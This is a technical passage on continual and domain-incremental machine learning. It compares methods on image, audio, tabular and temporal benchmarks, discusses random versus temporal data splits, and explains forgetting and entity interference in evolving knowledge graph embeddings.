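Kong and colleagues compared their method with eight others and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows six of the nine methods. CODA-Prompt blends prompts from a pool that all domains share, and MoE (mixture of experts) routes images among small expert modules. GraphKeeper was originally designed for graph data. Each cell gives final accuracy in per cent, followed by forgetting in points.

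| Method | DomainNet | CORe50 | Office-Home | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 53.6 / 21.5 | 99.1 / 0.8 | 87.2 / 4.7 | 67.8 / 12.9 |
| MoE | 63.6 / 17.9 | 99.3 / 0.5 | 87.5 / 1.8 | 81.4 / 8.3 |
| GraphKeeper | 51.8 / 8.6 | 98.2 / 0.3 | 22.6 / 0.6 | 61.6 / 1.9 |
| SOYO | 51.2 / 2.0 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 72.3 / 0.3 | 78.3 / 2.4 |
| DUCT | 66.4 / 4.1 | 94.4 / 0.4 | 87.2 / 4.3 | 71.2 / 39.0 |
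| Drift-adaptive | 61.8 / 4.0 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 87.8 / 0.2 | 79.4 / 6.7 |

No method was the most accurate on every benchmark. DUCT led on DomainNet, MoE led on CDDB-Hard, and the drift-adaptive method led on the other two, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Low forgetting didn't guarantee a good model. GraphKeeper forgot 0.6 points on Office-Home, but its accuracy there was only 22.6%. To see how much a method had learned before it forgot anything, we can add the forgetting back. Forgetting leaves out the last domain, so with T domains

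average best accuracy = final accuracy + forgetting · (T − 1)/T

For SOYO on DomainNet this gives 51.2 + 2.0 · 5/6 = 52.9%, and for CODA-Prompt 53.6 + 21.5 · 5/6 = 71.5%. CODA-Prompt learned the domains much better than SOYO but then forgot a great deal. Because SOYO forgot very little, their final accuracies differ by only 2.4 points.

For DUCT on CDDB-Hard, the same calculation gives an impossible average best accuracy of 71.2 + 39.0 · 4/5 = 102.4%. So 71.2 and 39.0 can't both follow the paper's definitions, which give every domain equal weight. DUCT may well have forgotten a lot in these runs, but 39.0 points isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

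### How do the rivals score elsewhere?

Kong and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so a low score may be due to their set-up rather than the method. Zhou and colleagues tested DUCT in the same domain orders on three of the benchmarks, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

| DUCT's final accuracy | Zhou and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 68.5 | 66.4 |
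| Office-Home | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| CDDB-Hard | 84.3 | 71.2 |

The first two results agree well, but DUCT did 13 points worse on CDDB-Hard in the newer study. Zhou and colleagues also found that DUCT forgot less on CDDB-Hard than any other method they tested. They give its forgetting as 0.12 without a unit. Even if this means 12 points, it is less than a third of 39.0.

SOYO's results differ even more between two studies by the same three researchers. Oh and colleagues reported 69.9% on DomainNet, the highest score in their study among methods that kept the pretrained network frozen, while Kong and colleagues reported 51.2%. On Office-Home, the figures were 85.1% and 72.3%. The two studies used different pretrained networks and divided the data differently, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. SOYO's 51.2% is therefore weak evidence against training a selector. Wang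 and colleagues, who introduced SOYO, reported that it consistently beat its rivals on six benchmarks.

The CORe50 scores also depend on the set-up. Kong and colleagues randomly split each session's images into training and test sets. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so many test images probably closely matched training images, which would help explain why almost every method scored above 98%. Zhou and colleagues trained on eight indoor sessions and tested on three outdoor ones. Their version is harder, but it measures generalisation to new conditions rather than forgetting of old ones.

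### Which domains and classes suffer?

Average accuracy can hide severe losses on individual domains. When Oh and colleagues ran CODA-Prompt on DomainNet, accuracy on QuickDraw fell from 68.4% just after the model trained on it to 21.2% at the end of the sequence, and accuracy on infographics fell from 45.0% to 24.4%. Infographics came second in the sequence and QuickDraw fourth, so the domain learned earlier lost fewer points. Kong and colleagues likewise found that training order alone couldn't explain which domains a fine-tuned network forgot.

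Classes also differ, partly because of the uneven label frequencies that Li and colleagues studied. Drift-based protection can respond to these differences because it treats each class in each domain separately. However, it protects a class's old position even if that position was already poor.

Small domains also make averages noisy. In the version of CDDB-Hard that Oh and colleagues used, a source called SAN has only 33 test images but counts for a fifth of the overall average. One more correct answer raises accuracy on SAN by 3 percentage points and the overall average by 0.6.

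### Does the order of domains matter?

The order of the domains matters a great deal for some methods. Zhou and colleagues tested five domain orders on CDDB-Hard. Replay and iCaRL could each store ten examples per class, and iCaRL was also designed to preserve the old model's outputs.

| First source (total images) | Replay | iCaRL | DUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN (440) | 50.9 | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| WhichFaceIsReal (2,000) | 50.1 | 49.8 | 85.5 |
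| BigGAN (4,000) | 75.3 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| GauGAN (10,000) | 77.3 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| Wild (10,500) | 62.5 | 76.3 | 84.9 |

Replay and iCaRL did no better than chance when training began with either of the two smallest sources. A poor start may be the cause, though later sources had thousands of images. DUCT's accuracy hardly changed, probably because it tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained network for each domain.

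The order that starts with GauGAN is the usual one, and the only one Kong and colleagues used in their comparison. It is also the order in which iCaRL did best, beating DUCT by more than four points. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds can't reveal this dependence on order.

On DomainNet, DUCT's final accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 68.5% over five domain orders, while plain fine-tuning ranged from 16.7% to 35.8%. Fine-tuning did worst when the first domain was QuickDraw, whose doodles seem to be a poor foundation for recognising photographs and paintings. *Language as an Anchor* found a similar weakness in PINA, which relies heavily on its first domain. According to *Time to Fake It* (2026), PINA freezes its main network after that domain and aligns later domains with it.

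The frozen network with class averages had the same final accuracy for every domain order, because its features never change and an average doesn't depend on which domain came first.

### How much comes from pretraining?

That network reached 75.7% on Office-Home with its pretrained weights frozen. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, and many of the same kinds of object appear in Office-Home and DomainNet. When a domain of ordinary photographs first appears in the training sequence, the network may therefore have already been trained on similar images.

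Oh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding trainable layers to their modules raised accuracy on DomainNet's QuickDraw from 64.1% to 69.8% but left accuracy on its photographs unchanged at about 87%, apparently because the network had little left to learn about photographs.

Some test images may even be in the pretraining data, because both include pictures from the web. A high score would then partly reflect memorisation. Researchers can't distinguish this from a general skill at recognising objects using the results on photographs, so they would need to search the pretraining data for copies of the test images. Any overlap would probably favour methods that freeze the network, since they preserve everything it learned in pretraining.

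### A sound test without outside data

The 2026 DCASE sound-classification challenge removed most of this uncertainty by banning outside data and pretrained feature extractors. Casciotti and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the first domain and gave it to every team without that domain's audio. Teams then trained it on the second and third domains in turn. The test recordings had no domain labels.

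| System | First domain | Second domain | Third domain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.2 | 49.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| 1st place | 87.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| 3rd place | 88.8 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 76.9 |
| 14th place | 72.7 | 82.0 | 45.3 | 66.7 |

The winning system scored slightly below the baseline on the first domain but beat it by 32 and 28 points on the new domains. The 14th-placed system learned the second domain as well as the winner did, but scored 16 points below the baseline on the first.

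Twenty of the 21 teams changed the network's structure, for example by adding separate modules for each domain. The third-placed team estimated how likely each domain was and weighted its modules by those estimates, to avoid relying on a single guess.

The winning system, described in *Domain-Incremental Audio Classification Using Domain-Specific Experts and Prototype Classifier* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026), joins 2,048 numbers from each of five frozen experts into one vector and compares that vector with a learned prototype for each of the ten classes.

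This design created a problem during training because the team no longer had the second-domain audio by the time the third-domain experts existed, so they couldn't compute the new experts' features for that audio. They trained a small network on third-domain recordings to predict the later experts' features from the earlier experts' features, then used it to fill in the missing values.

Two of the five experts had been trained from scratch on a single domain, one on the second and one on the third. Without them, accuracy on the development data for those domains fell from about 77% to 63.5%. Park and colleagues found that including these experts mattered more than filling in missing features or replaying artificial recordings. Better experts also made the largest difference in the image experiments by Oh and colleagues.

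## What happens when tasks are periods of time?

Domains such as hospitals or cameras have clear boundaries, but many datasets can be divided only by date. Researchers then treat each month or year as a task, train on earlier data and test on later data. This is more realistic than a jump from photographs to doodles, because fashion, vocabulary and medical practice change over the years. However, researchers have to choose where to divide the data, and a fall in accuracy can have more than one cause.

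### Random splits and temporal splits

Researchers hold back some of the data as a test set to estimate how well a model will do. In a random split, they pick the test examples by chance, whatever their date. In a temporal split, they train the model on everything before a cutoff date and test it on what comes after.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of examples from the years it was trained on and 15% of examples from the next two years. With ten years of data, a random split puts examples from every year into both the training set and the test set, so the measured error is 5%. A temporal split that trains on the first eight years and tests on the last two gives 15%. The model will only see new data once it is in use, so 15% is the better estimate of its error there.

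The right split depends on how the predictions will be used, though. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people working with the same table of transactions. One wants to find past frauds for an investigation, and a random split suits this because the unlabelled transactions come from the same period as the labelled ones. The other wants to block new frauds as they happen and needs a temporal split.

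In *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, random splitting raised AUC by an average of 0.057. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example, such as a delayed flight, above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a simple network, AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645.

The size of this effect varies, even within one dataset. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained three models on five days of data to predict clicks on adverts, and tested them on the following days. On the first test day, random splitting made AUC look about 0.014 too high for every model. When the training window moved forward by one day, the gap on its first test day was below 0.001. Part of the first gap may come from the amount of data, because the random-split models had 20% more training examples than the first window and only 1% more than the second.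 But two to three days after the second window, the random split again looked better, by 0.009 to 0.019. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which predicts how far posts and papers spread, also found that the inflation depends on the dataset.

A temporal split can introduce its own bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only completed trials. Splitting them by start date fills the test set with short trials, because longer ones that began at the same time are still running. The study sorts the trials by completion date instead, which makes the training and test sets more similar.

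### Are periods natural domains?

The boundaries between periods are mostly chosen for convenience. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) divides hospital records into three-year blocks because the source omits the exact year of admission to protect patients. A new block does not necessarily mark a change at the hospital. The paper's definition explicitly allows two neighbouring periods to have the same distribution, like the hospital scans from February and March.

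Distance in time also doesn't reliably measure how different two periods are. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared inputs from different dates and found weekly and yearly cycles in insurance data, as well as a long-term trend. A Monday can resemble the following Monday more than the Sunday in between. In the advertising data, the mismatch between predicted and actual click rates didn't grow steadily with the number of days since training, although Liu had expected it to.

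Some methods need a set of domains to compare, so researchers have to construct them. Yao and colleagues do this by sliding a window along the timeline. With seven years of data and a three-year window, the domains are years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7, and consecutive domains share two years.

### Keeping the past or predicting the future

In the accuracy matrix R(i, j) used to measure forgetting, entries with j < i are tests on periods the model has already trained on, and entries with j > i are tests on later periods. Most work on domain-incremental learning is about the first group, but a lender scoring next month's applicants cares about the second.

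The two aims can require different models. Yao and colleagues mention that the phrase "neural network attack" used to be popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. For a title containing that phrase, "security" would be the best guess when sorting an archive of old papers by field, but "machine learning" might be the best guess for next year's papers. A model that sees only the title can't give both answers, and the same problem arises when any two domains have conflicting labels.

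### Wild-Time

Wild-Time tests how well models trained on data from earlier years perform on data from later years. It has six tasks drawn from five datasets, with the hospital records used for two of the tasks. The table shows the scores of ordinary training on held-out examples from the training years and on the later years, and the score of the best method on the later years. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where they are AUC times 100.

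| Task | Training → test years | Training years | Later years | Best on later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from yearbook photos | 1930–1970 → 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | SWA, 84.3 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2012 → 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | Ordinary training, 54.1 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 → 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | EWC, 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 → 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | CORAL-T, 78.0 |
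| News category, from headlines | 2012–2015 → 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | Mixup, 71.2 |
| Research field, from paper titles | 2007–2016 → 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | EWC, 50.4 |

(The paper gives conflicting dates for the satellite images. The ones here match its image counts.)

The abstract puts the average drop at 20%. The scores above fall by 11.5 points on average, which is 14.6% of the starting score.

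The 13 methods included ordinary training, which pools all the data up to the cutoff and ignores the dates. Four trained on one period after another: fine-tuning, EWC, a similar penalty method called synaptic intelligence, and A-GEM. Five were designed to find patterns that hold across periods or examples. For instance, CORAL-T penalises differences between the features of different time windows, and mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples. Two first learned image features without labels, and SWA averaged the network's weights during training.

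No method beat ordinary training on all six tasks. Several beat it on some, but each result is an average of only three runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For deaths in hospital, the standard deviation of ordinary training's score was 9 points, more than CORAL-T's 5-point lead over it.

The fixed evaluation described above uses one cutoff per task. In the streaming evaluation, each period in turn becomes the cutoff, and the test covers the next few periods, such as ten years for the yearbook photos and three for the headlines. The streaming evaluation is closer to how companies update models, and it led to much the same conclusions.

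On the paper titles, fine-tuning did worse than ordinary training on the training years (51.4% against 53.8%) but better on the later ones (50.3% against 45.9%), presumably because it finished on the most recent papers. EWC scored highest on the later years, but only 0.1 points above plain fine-tuning, so protecting old skills added almost nothing. Favouring recent data doesn't always help. On the satellite images, fine-tuning scored about ten points below ordinary training on both old and new years.

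### Datasets chosen because performance dropped

We can't use the average drop in Wild-Time to estimate how much models usually decline, because Yao and colleagues accepted a dataset only if performance fell substantially between training and test years. They also tried cutoffs that put 40% to 80% of the timeline in the training set, and chose the one with the largest gap.

One dataset left out of the benchmark involves predicting the level of precipitation from weather measurements. Accuracy on later months was 46.1% for a model trained only on earlier months and 47.6% for one trained on data from all months. The benchmark excluded this dataset because the gap was so small, and excluded a drug-discovery dataset because its drop in performance was too sudden. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies, since testing them requires a problem to fix, but it means the benchmark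 can't show how common the problem is.

Selection also produced the fixed output space in the headlines task. The original collection, from the news site HuffPost, has about 200,000 headlines in 41 categories. Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, which left 63,907 headlines. This excluded any category that the site introduced or dropped in those years. An editor using such a classifier in 2012 would have had to add new categories as they appeared, which is class-incremental learning. Label frequencies still change over time in all six tasks, so the tasks are domain-incremental only under the looser definition.

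### Is the newer data harder?

A model may do worse on later years because it is out of date, or because the later examples are harder for any model. To check this in Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues trained a second model on data from all years and tested it on the same later years. On headlines, the first model's score fell from 79.4% on the training years to 70.4% on the later years. The second model scored 78.1% on the later years, so most of the drop seems to come from a lack of recent training data. For deaths in hospital, training on all years raised the score from 72.9 to 91.0.

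For readmission, by contrast, accuracy on the later years fell from 61.3% to 57.2% when the training data covered all years, so outdated training data can't easily explain that task's drop over time. The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of the model trained on all years, because the later-year test set normally contains every example from those years, and some of them may have been in that model's training data.

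Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that harder data explain a good part of the gap, and propose measures that take this into account. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Their *temporal transfer ratio* is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The ratio divides the old model's accuracy on period τ by the accuracy of a fresh model trained on that period. A ratio of 0.9 means that the old model is 90% as accurate as the fresh one. The ratio is capped at 1 if the old model does better.

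The *stability horizon* is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is still at least some tolerance δ. The *temporal adaptation score* divides the old model's average accuracy over the next few periods by the average accuracy of the fresh models for those periods. Take a model trained in 2010, with 80% accuracy that year:

| Test year | Model from 2010 | Fresh model | Transfer ratio |
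|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 72% | 80% | 0.90 |
| 2012 | 60% | 75% | 0.80 |
| 2013 | 42% | 70% | 0.60 |

By 2013 the old model has lost 38 points. The fresh model is also 10 points below 80%, so we can attribute 10 of the lost points to harder data and the other 28 to the old model's age. The adaptation score is 58 / 75, or 77%. The stability horizon is one year if δ = 0.9, two years if δ = 0.8 and three years if δ = 0.6.

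Iovine and colleagues report that a model trained on yearbook photos up to about 1970 had an accuracy of roughly 99% at the time of training and 77% afterwards, with an adaptation score near 90%. Dividing 77% by 0.9 implies that fresh models averaged about 86% in the later years. By that estimate, 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder data and 9 from the model's age.

The Wild-Time check suggests that difficulty has a much smaller effect in the same photos. A model trained on all years scored 94.6% on the years after 1970, about three points below the 98.0% for the training years. The two estimates cover different periods and use different reference models, and the choice of reference model matters a lot. A fresh model can do badly because its period has few training examples. The transfer ratio then makes the data look hard and the old model look well adapted.

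The results on satellite images don't support the argument. Fine-tuning averaged 32.5% accuracy on the current year and 27.1% on later years, so it kept 83% of its current-year accuracy. Its adaptation score, which compares it with fresh models, was 75.9%, which made the decline look worse.

Iovine and colleagues also report that fine-tuning stayed stable on these images for an average of 5.1 years. They set δ to 0.6, which permits a relative loss of 40%. If a fresh model had 50% accuracy, the old one would still count as stable at 30%, which few operators would accept. Four of the ten models still counted as stable at the tests' six-year limit and might have lasted longer. The formula uses the last period above the tolerance, so it ignores any earlier dip below it.

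A third measure, the *drift horizon*, takes the differences between the model's later accuracy and its starting accuracy, subtracts a small allowance from each, and records when their sum passes a threshold. It uses raw accuracy and counts improvements as well as losses, so it can't separate an ageing model from harder data. Fine-tuning averages 6.4 years, but eight of the ten models never crossed the threshold and were given a placeholder value of 7.

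### Which kinds of network hold up best?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared how the performance of different kinds of neural network changes on data from after their training period. For the yearbook photos, they used 104 years between 1905 and 2013. For each possible cutoff year, they trained each network on all the photos up to that year and tested it on every year, with five random seeds. They averaged the results into a current score (on the last year of training), a future score (on all later years), and a *decay*, the difference between the two.

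Of the 21 networks, 12 learned from the photos alone, and 9 were frozen pretrained networks with a small trainable classifier on top. The simplest were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every pixel connects to every unit of the first layer. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect the same small patterns anywhere in the image.

The table shows four of them. Guessing would score about 50%, so the last column shows how much of a network's lead over guessing remained in future years.

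| Network | Current | Future | Decay | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 69% |
| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 63% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit their own period best also degrade fastest. They suggest that CNNs learn fine details, particularly around the eyes, that separate the classes well in one era but stop working as styles change.

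The CNN lost the most points, but it was the most accurate network both before and after the cutoff, and its future score was higher than the small MLP's current one. It also kept a larger share of its lead over guessing than the MLP did. The CNN is therefore the best choice for these photos despite its decay. The exception would be a very long wait before retraining, because all the networks scored close to guessing on the most distant years.

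The networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of design from that of size. Among the MLPs, the small one lost 7.1 points and the larger two lost more than 12.

The change in accuracy on later years depends heavily on the cutoff date, which averages over all the cutoffs don't show. CNNs trained up to 1944 were 16.7 points less accurate on later years. Those trained up to 1978 were 5.3 points more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself, probably because photos from around that time were harder to classify than later ones. That fits the claim by Iovine and colleagues that difficulty changes over time, though in this case the data became easier.

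The text experiments had mixed results. For predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, a small transformer had the second-lowest error on current reviews and the lowest on future ones. But the ranking reversed for some models trained only on reviews from early 2014. A recurrent network, which reads words in order, had a lower error than a network that ignores word order on current reviews (0.790 versus 0.885) but a higher error on future ones (1.073 versus 0.986). For sorting research papers into seven fields, nearly all the networks had similar scores and lost about three points of AUC.

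### Do temporal splits change which method wins?

The best evidence that data drifts from one period to the next comes from tabular data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets from popular benchmarks and judged that 53 might drift over time. Only 15 had the dates needed to test for it.

Rubachev and colleagues put together eight industrial datasets with dates, on subjects such as loan defaults, delivery times and the weather. To isolate the effect of the type of split, they made three temporal splits of each dataset, in which the test data came later than the training data, and three random splits, all with the same number of examples. They ran four methods 15 times on every split. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had a clearer lead over neural networks with random splits, and its lead shrank on six of the eight datasets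 with temporal splits. They suspect that XGBoost benefits from clues about time that leak through a random split.

TabR, a network that looks up similar rows in the training data, also did relatively better with random splits. With those splits, it beat a plain network on cooking times and insurance, but it was slightly worse on both in the main temporal evaluation. One likely reason is that the rows it looks up are out of date by the time of the test data.

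Cai and Ye found that the ranking also depends on the choice of validation set, which developers use to tune a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues validated on the newest data before the cutoff and trained on older data. Cai and Ye kept the same future test set but picked the validation rows at random from the whole period before the cutoff, and test performance rose by an average of 2.2% across 11 methods.

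This result is consistent with the case against random test sets, because the models were still tested on future data. Random validation helped largely because it let the models train on newer rows. When Cai and Ye kept the validation set fixed and only moved the training data closer to the test date, three methods improved by 1.6% on average. They recommend training on the newest data and validating on the oldest, which gave the same overall gain as random validation with much less variation between runs. TabM, an ensemble of neural networks, had the best average rank with random validation, but CatBoost, another tree method, had the best rank with their split.

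Giving a model the date helps only slightly, if at all. Adding the timestamp as a plain number made almost no difference, and splitting it into year, month, day and so on made three networks 0.4% worse on average. Representing it as a set of daily, weekly, monthly and yearly waves, with an optional trend, improved them by 0.5%. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) also treats adaptation to time and the choice of validation split as largely separate matters. It describes temporal shifts in tabular data as mostly concept shifts, although covariate shift dominated in WhyShift's comparison between years.

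The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond IID*, covers 142 datasets and 11 models, including tabular foundation models. These are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. They led on small datasets and on random splits. On temporal splits with up to 100,000 training rows, they were competitive but not dominant. When the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, older tree-based and neural methods did better.

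## Do evolving knowledge graphs have a fixed output space?

Yao and colleagues kept the output space of Wild-Time's headlines task fixed by leaving out news categories that appeared or disappeared. This is harder with a knowledge graph, because much of the change consists of new things to name. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts written as *triples*, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Paris, capital of, France). *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Pons, Escolano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikidata, a large public graph, grew from 40 million entities in 2018 to 90 million in 2021.

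Researchers represent this growth as a series of *snapshots*. Each snapshot contains all the facts of the previous one plus some new ones, which may include new entities and relations. A model trains on the new facts of each snapshot in turn, usually without access to the old ones, and has to answer questions about both.

### How a model fills in a missing fact

The standard test is *link prediction*. The model receives an incomplete triple, such as (Paris, capital of, ?), and ranks entities by how plausibly they complete it. It does this with an *embedding*, which gives every entity and relation its own vector of numbers. TransE, the embedding model behind most of this research, treats a relation as a step through space. The head's vector plus the relation's vector should land on the tail's vector, and the model scores a triple by how far it misses:

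distance(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

Suppose each vector has two numbers, Paris is at (1, 2), and "capital of" is the step (3, 1). The step from Paris ends at (4, 3). If France is at (4, 3.1) and Germany is at (5, 3), France is 0.1 away from that point and Germany is 1 away, so the model outputs "France".

Training needs false facts too, but a knowledge graph records only true ones. The usual solution is to replace the head or tail of a true triple with a random entity, which gives false triples such as (Paris, capital of, Germany). Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Embedding Learning and Transfer for Growing Knowledge Graphs*, use this loss for each pair:

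max(0, γ + distance(true triple) − distance(false triple))

The loss is zero when the false triple's distance is at least γ larger than the true triple's. With γ = 1, the pair above has a loss of 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, so training still pushes Germany a little further away.

The usual measure of link prediction is *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right answers to three questions come 1st, 2nd and 10th, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Falling from 1st to 2nd place lowers a question's score by 0.5, while falling from 100th to 101st lowers it by almost nothing. Researchers first remove any other known right answers from the list, so a model asked for a city in France isn't penalized for ranking Lyon above Marseille when Marseille is the answer being scored.

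### Which questions have a fixed set of answers?

The same graph can supply questions with a fixed output space and questions without one.

| Question | Possible answers | Does a new entity add an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is (Paris, capital of, France) true? | True or false | No |
| (Paris, ?, France) | A fixed list of relations | No |
| (Paris, capital of, ?), from a closed list of countries | The countries on the list | No |
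| (Paris, capital of, ?), from the whole graph | Every entity so far | Yes |

Judging whether triples are true is the clearest case of domain-incremental learning, as long as true facts stay true. New facts change which triples the model sees, but the two possible answers stay the same. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) describes training in which every triple is labelled true or false. The model still has to grow to cover new entities, though. *Towards Improving Long-Tail Entity Predictions in Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Mirtaheri, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model with one stored vector per entity can't handle an entity that was absent from its training data.

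An evolving knowledge graph with a fixed set of relations has a fixed output space only if the model has to predict the relation. In *Learning to Evolve*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) study graphs in which the set of relations stays the same while the number of entities grows, a setting they consider typical of real use. They test link prediction, where the possible answers are entities, so the output space grows with each new entity.

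In ordinary link prediction, every new entity becomes a candidate answer to old questions as well as new ones. The right answer to (Paris, capital of, ?) is still France, but the model has more wrong answers to choose from. Pons and colleagues conclude that the problem has a domain-incremental side when new facts come from a different part of the graph, and a class-incremental side when they introduce new entities.

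### Two ways to lose an old answer

Training on new facts can move the vectors of old entities. If France moves to (4.6, 3.2) and Germany to (4.3, 3), France is off by 0.8 (the sum of the gaps in both coordinates) and Germany by 0.3, so the model now predicts "Germany". This is *representation drift*, the same kind of forgetting as in image classifiers.

The model can also stop ranking the correct answer first even when no old vector moves. Suppose France and Germany stay where they were, and a new snapshot adds Italy at (4, 2.95). Italy is off by only 0.05, so it outranks France. Pons and colleagues call this *entity interference*.

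The usual test of continual embeddings couldn't detect entity interference. It ranked each old question only against the entities that existed when the question's snapshot arrived, so Italy, added later, would never have been a candidate. This resembles task-incremental learning, because the candidate list identifies the question's snapshot. The corrected protocol ranks every question against all current entities.

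Pons and colleagues applied both protocols to eight datasets and eleven ways of training TransE. All eight come from FB15k-237, a set of facts from the Freebase graph, and end with the same 14,541 entities and 237 relations, but they grow in different ways. Cui and colleagues built ENTITY, RELATION, FACT and HYBRID to isolate different kinds of growth.

| Dataset | Entities at the start | Growth in entities | Relations at the start | Largest fall in MRR from the correction |
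|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY | 2,909 | 400% | 233 | 26.5% |
| GraphEqual | 2,908 | 400% | 226 | 20.9% |
| GraphHigher | 900 | 1,516% | 197 | 18.0% |
| HYBRID | 8,628 | 69% | 86 | 17.4% |
| GraphLower | 7,505 | 94% | 237 | 14.4% |
| FACT | 10,513 | 38% | 237 | 2.9% |
| PS-CKGE | 13,530 | 7% | 237 | 1.0% |
| RELATION | 11,560 | 26% | 48 | 0.6% |

The correction matters most where many entities arrive late. GraphHigher grows the most but isn't the most affected, probably because over half of its facts come from its last snapshot, and questions from that snapshot had the full candidate list under either protocol.

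### Why frozen embeddings seemed to forget nothing

The first snapshot goes through the most updates, so its questions separate the two causes best. The table gives MRR on those questions right after the model learned them and again at the end of training. FastKGE freezes old embeddings and trains small add-on modules for new entities and relations.

| Dataset and method | After the first snapshot | At the end, old candidates only | At the end, all candidates |
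|---|---|---|---|
| RELATION, fine-tuning | 0.259 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| RELATION, FastKGE | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| ENTITY, fine-tuning | 0.303 | 0.180 | 0.130 |
| ENTITY, EWC | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| ENTITY, FastKGE | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.179 |

On RELATION, drift reduced the MRR of fine-tuning by almost three quarters, and interference had no measurable effect. Freezing the old vectors prevented nearly all of the drop.

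On ENTITY, FastKGE's score stayed at 0.332 under the old protocol because neither the old vectors nor the candidates had changed. Against all candidates, it fell to 0.179, a loss of 46%. EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, also showed no forgetting under the old protocol but lost more than a third of its score against all candidates.

The two losses aren't directly comparable, because drift can reduce the loss measured as interference. Suppose drift moves France from 1st to 2nd place, which lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5, and Italy then pushes it to 3rd, which lowers it by another 0.17. With frozen vectors, Italy alone would have pushed France from 1st to 2nd, a loss of 0.5. Fine-tuning has a smaller interference loss on ENTITY than FastKGE (0.050 against 0.153), but this doesn't show that it handles new entities better, because many of its old answers had already dropped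 in rank.

A longer list of candidates also makes the test harder for any model. When Pons and colleagues retrained TransE from scratch on all the facts in ENTITY, its MRR over all questions still fell by 11% under the correction, from 0.237 to 0.211, while FastKGE's fell by 25%. So not all of the 25% is forgetting, but more than half of it seems to come from how FastKGE learned.

### Why retraining wins on ENTITY after the correction

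Under the old protocol, five of the seven specialised methods beat retraining on ENTITY. The best, ETT-CKGE, scored 0.259. After the correction it scored 0.200, and retraining came first with 0.211.

A likely reason is that sequential training leaves out some useful false triples. The model learns (Paris, capital of, France) before Italy is added to the graph, so it can't train on (Paris, capital of, Italy) as a false triple. Later training positions Italy using Italy's own facts, and nothing pushes it away from the point where the "capital of" step from Paris ends. Retraining combines the old facts with all the entities, so (Paris, capital of, Italy) can appear as a false triple. Pons and colleagues show only that retrained embeddings resist interference better, and they didn't test this explanation.

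A direct remedy is to penalise newcomers that rank too high. *Matched Excess-Outranker Regularization for Candidate-Set Interference in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) compares the pressure from new entities on an old answer with the pressure from similar old entities, and adds a penalty only if the newcomers exert more. This leaves the model free to rank a new entity highly when it deserves it. Over eight paired runs on ENTITY, the penalty raised MRR on old questions by 0.0057 compared with replay. The gain was consistent, with a 95% lower bound of 0.0052, but it is tiny next to the losses in the table above. (The experiment used a different embedding model, ComplEx, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

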